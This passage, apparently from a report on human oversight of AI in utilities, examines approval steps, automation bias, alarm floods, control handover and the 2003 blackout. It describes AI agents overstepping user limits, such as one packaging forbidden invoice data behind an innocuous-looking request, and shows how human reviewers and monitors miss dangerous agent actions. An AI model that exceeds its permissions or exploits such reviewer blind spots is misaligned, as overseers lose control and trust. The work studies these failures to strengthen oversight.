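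Suppose a storm has tripped a line, and the AI proposes closing a breaker to restore it. The proposal should state exactly which breaker to close, at which substation and by when, and the approval should cover only that command. If the AI changes the plan or another line trips after the operator has read the proposal, the approval should lapse and the system should require a new one.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Its approval screen takes the description of the pending action from separate recording software, not from the agent's own account.

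The operator then needs to see what the command will do. They can't tell from "Close breaker 14" that a crew reported working on that line an hour ago. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

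An action that looks safe can be dangerous because of earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the user has forbidden sending this data. On a power grid, an operator could approve four switching steps that each seem sensible but together leave a hospital with a single supply line. The approval screen therefore has to show the combined effect of the steps so far.

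The next step is an independent check, which for the breaker is a call to the repair crew or a lock that the crew controls. If time allows, the operator should make this check before reading the AI's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before forming their own.

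Refusing an action has to be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An operator who has to build a new switching plan by hand after each refusal faces the same pressure, and has to do that work while a power line is heating up.

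People often need more options than a plain yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's platform for AI agents has one tier for simple confirmation and another that returns control to the person, who can change the details before the action runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends distinguishing between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. A grid operator who rejects an action might mean "not this breaker yet" or "do not restore this line from the north today". If the system can't record the second kind of rejection, the AI may propose nearly the same plan a minute later.

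### What happens if nobody answers

A request for approval can also expire before anyone responds. In a true approval system, the AI then doesn't carry out the proposed action. If it acts anyway, the person is on the loop rather than in it.

The better default depends, like the choice of mode, on whether waiting would do more harm than most mistakes. Holding also needs a definition. For chlorine dosing, it should mean keeping the last normal dose, because stopping the chlorine could also make people ill.

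| Function | If nobody answers in time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a breaker to restore a line | Hold: the breaker stays open | A crew may be touching the line |
| Opening a breaker on an overheating line | Hold, but a protective relay opens it at the temperature limit | The relay prevents the worst damage without the AI |
| Changing chlorine to a dose outside the normal range | Hold at the last normal dose and call a second operator | Both a wrong dose and no dose can cause illness |
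| Choosing which districts lose power | Call a second manager; if frequency falls too far, cut power in the agreed order | Doing nothing could black out the region |
| Scheduling a pump repair | Hold and pass the request to the duty engineer | There are days to spare |

Each request also needs a named recipient. Mussi and colleagues write that in air traffic management, airlines, airports, technical staff and the military may all contribute to a decision, but one supervisor or controller typically makes the final choice. A request sent to "the control room" can expire while everyone assumes someone else is handling it.

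### What the reviewer adds

An approver's value depends on how many wrong actions they stop and how many good ones they refuse. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals a year and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. An approver who catches 70% of those stops 14 and lets six through. The approver also refuses 3% of the 980 good proposals, or about 29.

Now suppose an improved AI is wrong on only 0.2% of its proposals, or twice a year. The reviewer rarely sees a mistake, so they get little practice at spotting them and catch only 40%. The table compares the two cases, assuming eight minutes of review per proposal. All the rates are illustrative.

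| | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals a year | 20 | 2 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong actions stopped | 14 | 0.8 |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 6 | 1.2 |
| Good proposals refused | 29 | 30 |
| Good proposals refused for each wrong action stopped | 2 | 37 |
| Hours of review for each wrong action stopped | 9.5 | 167 |

The system has become safer, since wrong actions carried out have fallen from six a year to about one. But nearly all of the safety now comes from the AI. The reviewer, who used to stop a wrong action every few weeks, now stops four over five years and still rejects as many good proposals as before.

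Whether those four are worth the trouble depends on what they would have done. Approval pays for itself if:

e × c × H > (1 − e) × r × D + T

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and H is the harm from one wrong action. r is the share of good proposals the reviewer refuses, D is the harm from one such refusal, and T is the cost of reviewing one proposal.

Leaving aside the time and money spent on review, requiring approval for the original AI's actions would be worthwhile whenever a wrong action did more than about twice the harm of a wrong refusal. With the improved AI, a wrong action would have to do more than 37 times the harm. Approval is still clearly worthwhile for closing a breaker, because a wrong action can kill a repair worker, while a wrong refusal usually means a longer power cut. It probably isn't worthwhile for filling storage tanks,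 because a wrong action lowers the water pressure for a few hours and a wrong refusal wastes some cheap electricity.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer spots every kind of error equally well. But the errors that remain after an AI's development may be the ones that look most like good proposals. The average catch rate would then overstate the share of these errors that the reviewer catches.

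### How well people catch wrong proposals

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the classic review of automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. Their review covers older automation.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence for nuclear safety work and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as approving a breaker closing when the crew list shows people on the line. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as when an operator approves a plan without looking for overloads because the AI listed none. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots who had said they would not shut down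 an engine on a false automated alert shut it down when the alert came.

The most detailed numbers come from medicine. In a randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians judged written cases with an AI's help. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. In other experiments that Stein cites, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after receiving automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

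*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts judging art with professionals judging skin conditions. When the AI's advice was misleading, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among the non-experts and from 51% to 44% among the professionals. The professionals kept their correct answers despite bad advice about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when good advice would have corrected their mistakes, the professionals followed it 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the gap.

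Resisting bad advice can conflict with accepting good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists who trusted the AI more were better at taking its correct advice and worse at rejecting its mistakes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people in a simulated collision-avoidance task followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left, which went against the usual rule. A 3% rate of wrong refusals may therefore be optimistic when an AI's good plans look odd to an experienced operator.

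These figures may not apply directly to control rooms. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, and all four studies that did not find bias tested experts on such work.

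Studies closer to critical infrastructure are encouraging but do not settle the main question. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 people in a simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had an AI that predicted failures before the alarm, named the cause and gave an exact setting, which the participant then entered by hand. The AI lowered perceived workload and improved situation awareness. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students diagnosed abnormal conditions at a nuclear plant. A decision-support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

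These results show that good advice helps. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as ideal and counted departures from them as errors, so their experiment could not show whether people would catch a bad setting.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked British air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two AI systems direct simulated traffic. The controllers found faults in the systems' decisions. For example, one system treated an aircraft as a conflict because a faster one was catching up behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The controllers were observing, without a queue of requests to approve, and Procter and colleagues give no error counts. Still, the study shows that skilled operators can recognise poor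 decisions when the display shows what the system is reacting to.

Grid operators may also start from too little trust. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic operators, who considered automation essential but worried about its reliability and about stress. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant. The survey was small and covered only attitudes, but it suggests that some approvers will refuse good proposals because of bad experiences with earlier tools.

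The broadest comparison is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI improved the result when people alone outperformed it, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI alone was better.

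This is a reason to ask, when choosing a mode of oversight, what the person would know that the AI does not. But the meta-analysis measured average performance, and a utility may accept a slightly worse average to avoid one electrocution.

### Explanations, confidence scores and forced delay

Designers often try to improve approval by having the AI explain itself. In the American study of clinicians, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline when the biased AI explained itself, and the improvement over biased AI without explanations was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. This is not very surprising, because an AI that has misread a sensor will usually base its explanation on the same misreading.

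Explanations are more useful when they make a fact easier to check. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an AI agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
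| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. With both of these screens, volunteers approved 7 out of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. Real mistakes would be much rarer and probably harder to notice.

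More information can also make a display harder to use. The controllers in the British study liked seeing one system's complete plans for every aircraft but found them "a lot to interpret". In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experienced controllers preferred a display called BlackBox, which gave a single clear solution. They warned that a heat map of possible conflicts could clutter the screen. Students were open to both. The display that operators like best may not be the one that helps them catch mistakes.

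Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people an AI's confidence scores. The scores could still help an operator decide which proposals to examine first, if engineers have checked them against the AI's actual error rate. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list measuring uncertainty among the work still needed for AI in grid control rooms.

Slowing people down has better support, though the evidence comes from an ordinary task. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this in a study of 199 people. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some saw it only on request. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

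Kang's *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs* proposes something similar for the main control rooms of nuclear plants. The central choice is when the operator sees the AI's conclusion, and the strength of the obstacle depends on the state of the plant and the time margin. The paper is a design proposal and does not report a trial. For a breaker closing with a two-minute margin, a utility could have the operator enter the crew's location before the AI's recommendation appears. This takes little time and, unlike a bare countdown, makes the operator check where the crew is.

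### When the requests keep coming

A grid operator might approve a few switching plans in a shift. An AI agent can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times in a session, and most of its requests are harmless. Software developers have the most experience with such frequent requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

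The checker missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused just six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the checker blocked. People therefore did worse on the commands where a second check was most needed. Adding their refusals to the checker's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was promoting the checker as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. A grid operator who knows that a crew is working on the line has much more reason to be careful. But the sample is large, and the effect is hard to dismiss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

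In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. People can judge a plan, and they see it before they are tired. A utility could therefore ask operators to approve a whole restoration plan instead of 20 separate switch movements. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. That trust is unsafe unless something enforces the plan, so the software would have to stop if the AI departed from it.

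Many users turn off approval requests altogether, as they had in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not necessarily stopped paying attention. They have moved from in the loop to on the loop, although nobody decided that they should.

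The usual remedy is to sort the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. A utility, for example, might forbid energising a line that a crew has locked, but allow small changes to pump schedules without approval.

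*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI agent. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve or reject every action, while others first set their own standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among participants with rules than among those who reviewed every action.

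People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so most of the rules still left the decision to a person each time. People personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. In this case, receiving fewer requests did not lead people to decide more carefully. Trained engineers who write rules for a specific plant should be able to choose "never" more often, and the rules will protect the plant only if they do.

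### How approval fails

Carelessness by the approver is only one reason approval can fail. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into five categories. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to closing a breaker.

| Category | Causes they list | Breaker example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Unexpected inputs, outputs or behaviour | The AI misreads a failed sensor and proposes closing onto a damaged line |
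| The process and workflow | Too little time, power or support; late notification; unrealistic expectations | The request arrives with 30 seconds left |
| The human-machine interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible outputs, poor screens, too little training | The screen leaves out the repair crew |
| The human | Automation bias, fatigue, stress, conflicting intentions, lack of courage | A tired operator approves without calling the crew |
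| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or expectations, other external pressure | Managers press for fast restoration figures |

The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 shows how the categories combine. The cathedral's fire detection was ordinary automation, not AI, but a person had to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. The system's message did not include the fire's exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone. He sent a guard on what should have been a six-minute climb, but the guard went to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who didn't pick up. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

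Most of the causes went beyond human error. A precise location on the screen would have helped, and so would a rule to alert the fire brigade if nobody confirmed or dismissed the alarm within a few minutes. By default, the call to the fire brigade waited until someone confirmed the alarm, even though delay was far more dangerous than a false alarm.

Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish arrangements by how much the person can contribute. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the AI's output proceed or stop it, as with a plain yes-or-no approval. In an "endpoint action", the person chooses from several options at the end, as an operator using GridOptions does. In an "involved interaction", the person and the AI pass the work back and forth. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, but its failures are more complicated, and many small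 exchanges can hide that the person has changed nothing important.

### When approval is more than a rubber stamp

Critics say that approval becomes a formality. Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest version of this criticism, arguing in a position paper on AI agents that prolonged use of AI wears down the attention and skill that approvers need, so "oversight degrades the overseer". The results from long coding sessions support their claim.

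The share of wrong proposals that a reviewer refuses is a more useful measure than the approval rate. If 98% of an AI's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is approving proposals without checking them. A utility can measure the share refused by planting wrong proposals in a simulator or in a live queue that blocks them from reaching equipment.

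Chiodo and colleagues draw on earlier work for four conditions of effective oversight. The person must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. The experiments suggest more specific requirements for an approval step:

- The operator can check at least one decisive fact without relying on the AI.
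- The time margin remains positive after the utility has doubled the drill time.
- Requests are few enough that the catch rate doesn't collapse by the end of a shift.
- Refusing takes no more effort than approving, and managers don't penalise reasonable refusals.
- One named person is responsible for each decision.

The last requirement comes from experiments that Stein cites. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely following a procedure did not reduce errors. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. A second approver may therefore add little unless they check a different source. Approvers who are held accountable also need a real chance to refuse, or their only role is to take the blame.

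Requiring approval to close a breaker can meet all of these requirements. The operator can phone the crew, gets only a few requests per shift, and can leave the power line dead if in doubt. Approval cannot meet them when an AI agent asks the same operator to confirm 200 routine settings a day, and telling the operator to pay more attention would not fix that. The utility should allow harmless settings within fixed limits, block dangerous ones, and require the operator's approval only for the few where a phone call could change the decision.

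## Supervising a system that acts by itself

The invented utility uses live supervision for only one of its six functions, adjusting the chlorine in drinking water. The AI changes the dose every few minutes and carries on unless the operator steps in. To prevent harm, the operator has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and take control before anyone drinks the water.

### From noticing to taking control

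Suppose the analyser that measures chlorine in the water leaving the treatment works starts to read too high. The AI lowers the dose until the reading is back on target, which leaves too little chlorine in the water even though the reading looks normal.

| Stage | What the operator has to do | What the system must supply | Time in drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that the reading no longer matches the water | A second analyser that the AI does not use, and an alarm when the two disagree | 2 min |
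| Understanding | Work out that the analyser has drifted and the dose is too low | Trends of the readings, the water flow and the AI's own changes to the dose | 8 min |
| Deciding | Choose between restoring the last normal dose, dosing by hand and closing the outlet | A short list of prepared actions, and the authority to use them without asking a manager | 3 min |
| Taking control | Take the pump from the AI and set the dose | A control that works without the AI, and proof that the pump has responded | 2 min |

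The utility allowed for 30 minutes, double the 15, when it chose the mode. With 110 minutes before harm, that left a time margin of 80 minutes. But the 110 minutes start when the dose goes wrong, while the 30 start when the alarm sounds. If the analysers take an hour to drift far enough apart to trigger the alarm, the margin is only 20 minutes. If they take 90 minutes, the margin is minus 10, and even a perfectly alert operator will be too late.

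An automatic controller tends to lengthen this delay. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate. A supervisor's screen should therefore show how much the AI is correcting as well as the result. A dose 30% below normal for the time of year is a clue to a possible fault, even when the chlorine reading is exactly on target.

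### What the system must show and accept

The international specification on this subject, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for control. The system must represent its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system therefore fails if its stop button doesn't work, however good its display, or if nobody can tell when to press the button.

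The specification separates being safe from working as specified. The AI in the chlorine example is working as specified, because it is holding the reading at its target, but it is in an unsafe state. A status light that shows only whether the software is running would stay green. The specification also counts uncertain states as unsafe, which suggests that control room operators who can't tell whether the dose is right should act as if it is wrong.

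TS 8200 describes three ways a controller can observe a system: requesting values, receiving signals from it, or watching its physical behaviour. Supervisors rarely request a value unless they already suspect a problem, and signals can stop without anyone noticing. Physical checks, such as a water sample, are slower but do not depend on the AI.

The specification defines transfer of control as a handover of control points, the switches and functions through which someone can command the system. One controller releases them and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The handover does not apply any command, so pressing "take control" does not change the dose. A crew that measures its response time only up to that press will overestimate its time margin.

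Handovers can go wrong in several ways. If the AI gives up control before the operator takes it, nobody is controlling the pump. If the AI doesn't give up control, the operator raises the dose and the AI lowers it again. The operator may also take over too little. If they take over the chlorine pump but leave the AI in charge of the water flow, the right dose keeps changing with the flow. In a good design, the AI holds a safe dose until the operator confirms the takeover, and the screen then shows who controls each pump.

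The worst case is what the specification calls an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or execute instructions, perhaps because a communication link has failed. If the link has failed, an override that uses the same link as the AI will not work. The utility needs another way to control the pump, such as a switch beside it, and should include the walk to the switch when estimating how long it takes to intervene.

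TS 8200 is more useful as a checklist than as proof that supervision works. Its controller may be a person or another machine, so meeting the two conditions does not show that a tired operator could use the controls. It also describes the ideal transfer of control as one within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity, so the utility has to set those limits itself. Sharma and Pursiainen infer from the specification that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. For the chlorine pump, the time available is 110 minutes minus however long the fault stays hidden.

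### Why watching is difficult

Bainbridge's main argument is that designers automate whatever they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These include checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't. The operator has to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than the operator, and has to take over in the most difficult conditions with little recent practice.

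She also drew on laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system failed, a question that became important in Ohio twenty years later.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the takeover problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys, either unaided or with an expert system, a rule-based program whose role ranged from giving advice to making every decision. When the system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They had seen the same facts but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and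 Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively watching the system's solutions instead of actively working through the problems themselves.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but performance and situation awareness were worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. On-the-loop supervision always involves this higher risk, because the AI both chooses the action and carries it out.

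Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, after testing licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator and not finding the predicted pattern. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails. The dispute still matters to utilities because much of the evidence for the effect comes from simplified laboratory tasks, while real operators have training, colleagues and many sources of information. Assuming that these cancel the effect would be unwise, but its size in a control room is unknown.

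There is little evidence on live supervision of modern AI by professional operators. The British air traffic controllers who found faults in two AI systems were watching simulated traffic and never had to take over. Most other recent experiments test AI that gives advice while a person still acts.

Faas and colleagues studied oversight as a real job at a university. For three months, eight tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but changes to the screen did not remove their doubts about whether their work mattered. A control room could avoid part of this problem by showing operators what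 happened after each intervention. This small study of past conversations is weak evidence about grid emergencies, but work that bores people within three months is unlikely to keep them alert for years.

### How long it takes to take over

The most precise takeover times come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. Averages for different conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised.

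The average takeover time understates how long drivers can take to resume control, because many experiments gave them only a few seconds. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator resume control without urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Even after taking over, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering in a study by Merat and colleagues (2014).

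These drivers were already in the driver's seat, looking at a road they understood. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. That interval is a better guide to the chlorine operator's job than 2.7 seconds, and it is consistent with the British nuclear regulator's 30-minute rule. If the operator gets no such preparation, the utility should either allow time for it after the alarm or give the operator regular tasks that keep their knowledge of the process current. For example, the operator could set the chlorine target at the start of each shift and predict the dose the AI will choose.

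### Too many alarms

Supervisors depend on alarms, but each additional alarm makes the others easier to miss. Chemical plants and refineries use two main guides, EEMUA 191 and ANSI/ISA-18.2, which give similar limits for one operator:

- An average of one alarm every ten minutes is probably acceptable.
- Two every ten minutes is about the most that an operator can manage over a long period.
- More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, in which nobody can be expected to deal with each alarm properly.

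Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. At 25 alarms a minute, they had no realistic chance of finding the few that mattered.

AI can use up this allowance quickly. Suppose a utility adds software that watches 600 pumps and raises a false alarm about each pump only once every 100 hours. Together, the pumps would still produce six false alarms an hour, the whole acceptable rate for one operator. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of AI alerts can delay people's responses or lead them to misread important information. The utility could send most pump warnings to a maintenance planner, who has days to respond, and reserve control-room alarms for problems that need action during the shift.

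Even a well-designed alarm is given limited credit in functional safety, the branch of engineering that calculates how far protective measures reduce risk. Analysts in the process industries normally assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, so they count on it to cut the frequency of an accident by no more than a factor of ten.

The limit makes sense because the response fails if any part of it fails. Suppose the sensor, the alarm and the pump each work 99% of the time when needed, and the operator responds correctly 95% of the time. The whole response then works 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 92%, of the time, and fails about once in 13 attempts. The alarm also usually runs on ordinary control software, for which IEC 61511, the process industries' safety standard, does not allow a claim above that limit.

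The operator's response can be credited with even a tenfold reduction in risk only if the alarm is independent of whatever caused the problem, the operator has enough time, and there is a clear written action to take. A warning from the same AI that chose the wrong dose gets no credit. Two alarms to the same operator do not cut the risk a hundredfold, because an operator who is busy or confused can miss both.

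If the AI would choose a dangerous dose once every five years, a good alarm response reduces that to once every 50 years. A utility that wants no more than one such event in 1,000 years needs a further twentyfold reduction from another safeguard, such as the separate device that blocks dangerous doses.

### The alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in the northern Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy. The company's control system was ordinary software, not AI, but its operators depended on it much as a supervisor depends on an AI's screen.

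The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), reconstructed the afternoon:

| Time | On the network | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are falling, but all main lines are still working | The alarm program stalls, and no warning of this appears |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips on a tree and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility, AEP, calls five minutes later |
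| 14:41–14:54 | | The main server fails, then its backup; automatic pages reach the IT staff |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | The IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again; an operator replies that there are no alarms, so no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and trips | No alarm; plants and other control centres start calling |
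| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips for the last time | |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the IT staff that something is "seriously sick" |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the wider collapse begins | |

For 88 minutes, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room recognised that the alarms had stopped. The system could have included an alarm for the failure of the alarm program, but it didn't. The backup server didn't help because the stalled program moved onto it unchanged, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid value, but there is no sign that any operator noticed.

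The system still held most of the information that the operators needed. It continued to collect valid measurements and could still send commands. In TS 8200's terms, the second condition for control largely held, but the first had failed, and the lack of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong. If the operators had known that the alarms had stopped working, they could have checked the screens manually, although this would have been slow. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

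IT staff nearby knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the operators, and after the restart they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the inquiry could not establish when he wrote it and found no sign that he mentioned the loss to colleagues. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, and one operator worked across the hall from the others.

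The telephone calls gave the operators another chance to notice the problem. AEP called about its end of a line, and the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes three times. In a large-scale error of omission, the operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, over the callers and concluded that the trouble was on someone else's network.

Operators at MISO, the regional coordinator, did receive signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but missed them. Each signal named a breaker and not a line, so someone had to look up what it meant. Around 15:00, MISO's analysis software was also listing several hundred possible violations of operating limits. More alarms would not have helped the operators see that Cleveland was losing its supply lines one after another.

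The operators had enough time to act. After the first major line failed at 15:05, industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to return to a secure condition, and the wider collapse came an hour after the failure. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland before 15:41 would have prevented the Sammis–Star trip. This is less than 2% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually cut off. The operators had the authority to make the cut, but FirstEnergy had few breakers that could disconnect customers remotely, and the operators had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator. Even if they had noticed the problem sooner, the last two stages might have been too slow.

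NERC, the industry's reliability body, objected to blaming the software. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the event to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming trees. That is a fair point about responsibility, but any supervised AI should still have the technical remedy, which is cheap. The alarm system can send a small test signal every minute, and a separate device can sound a horn when the signal stops. The signal must pass through the alarm program itself, because a server can pass its start-up checks while the program on it is still frozen, as FirstEnergy's did after it was restarted.

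### One person for many machines

Supervisors of large fleets do not watch every machine. Each machine runs by itself and asks for help when it is unsure, so a company can estimate how many helpers it needs:

People occupied = number of units × time per request / time between requests

Suppose 100 inspection robots each need 30 seconds of help every two hours (7,200 seconds). Together they take up 100 × 30 / 7,200, or about 0.4, of one helper's time. One helper therefore seems more than enough, although a robot waits about 21 seconds on average if requests arrive at random and vary in length as telephone calls do.

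If a storm confuses all the robots at once and each asks for help every five minutes, answering them would take 100 × 30 / 300, or 10 people. Those 10 would have no spare time to clear the backlog when several requests arrived together, so the queue would keep growing. Eleven people would bring the average wait back to about 20 seconds.

With only one helper, the fleet nearly stops. The helper can answer two requests a minute, so it takes 50 minutes to get around all 100 robots. Each robot works for five minutes, asks for help and then stands still for about 45 minutes, so about 90 of the 100 are waiting at any moment. The surge doesn't have to be extreme to start a backlog, since one helper is fully occupied when each robot asks once every 50 minutes.

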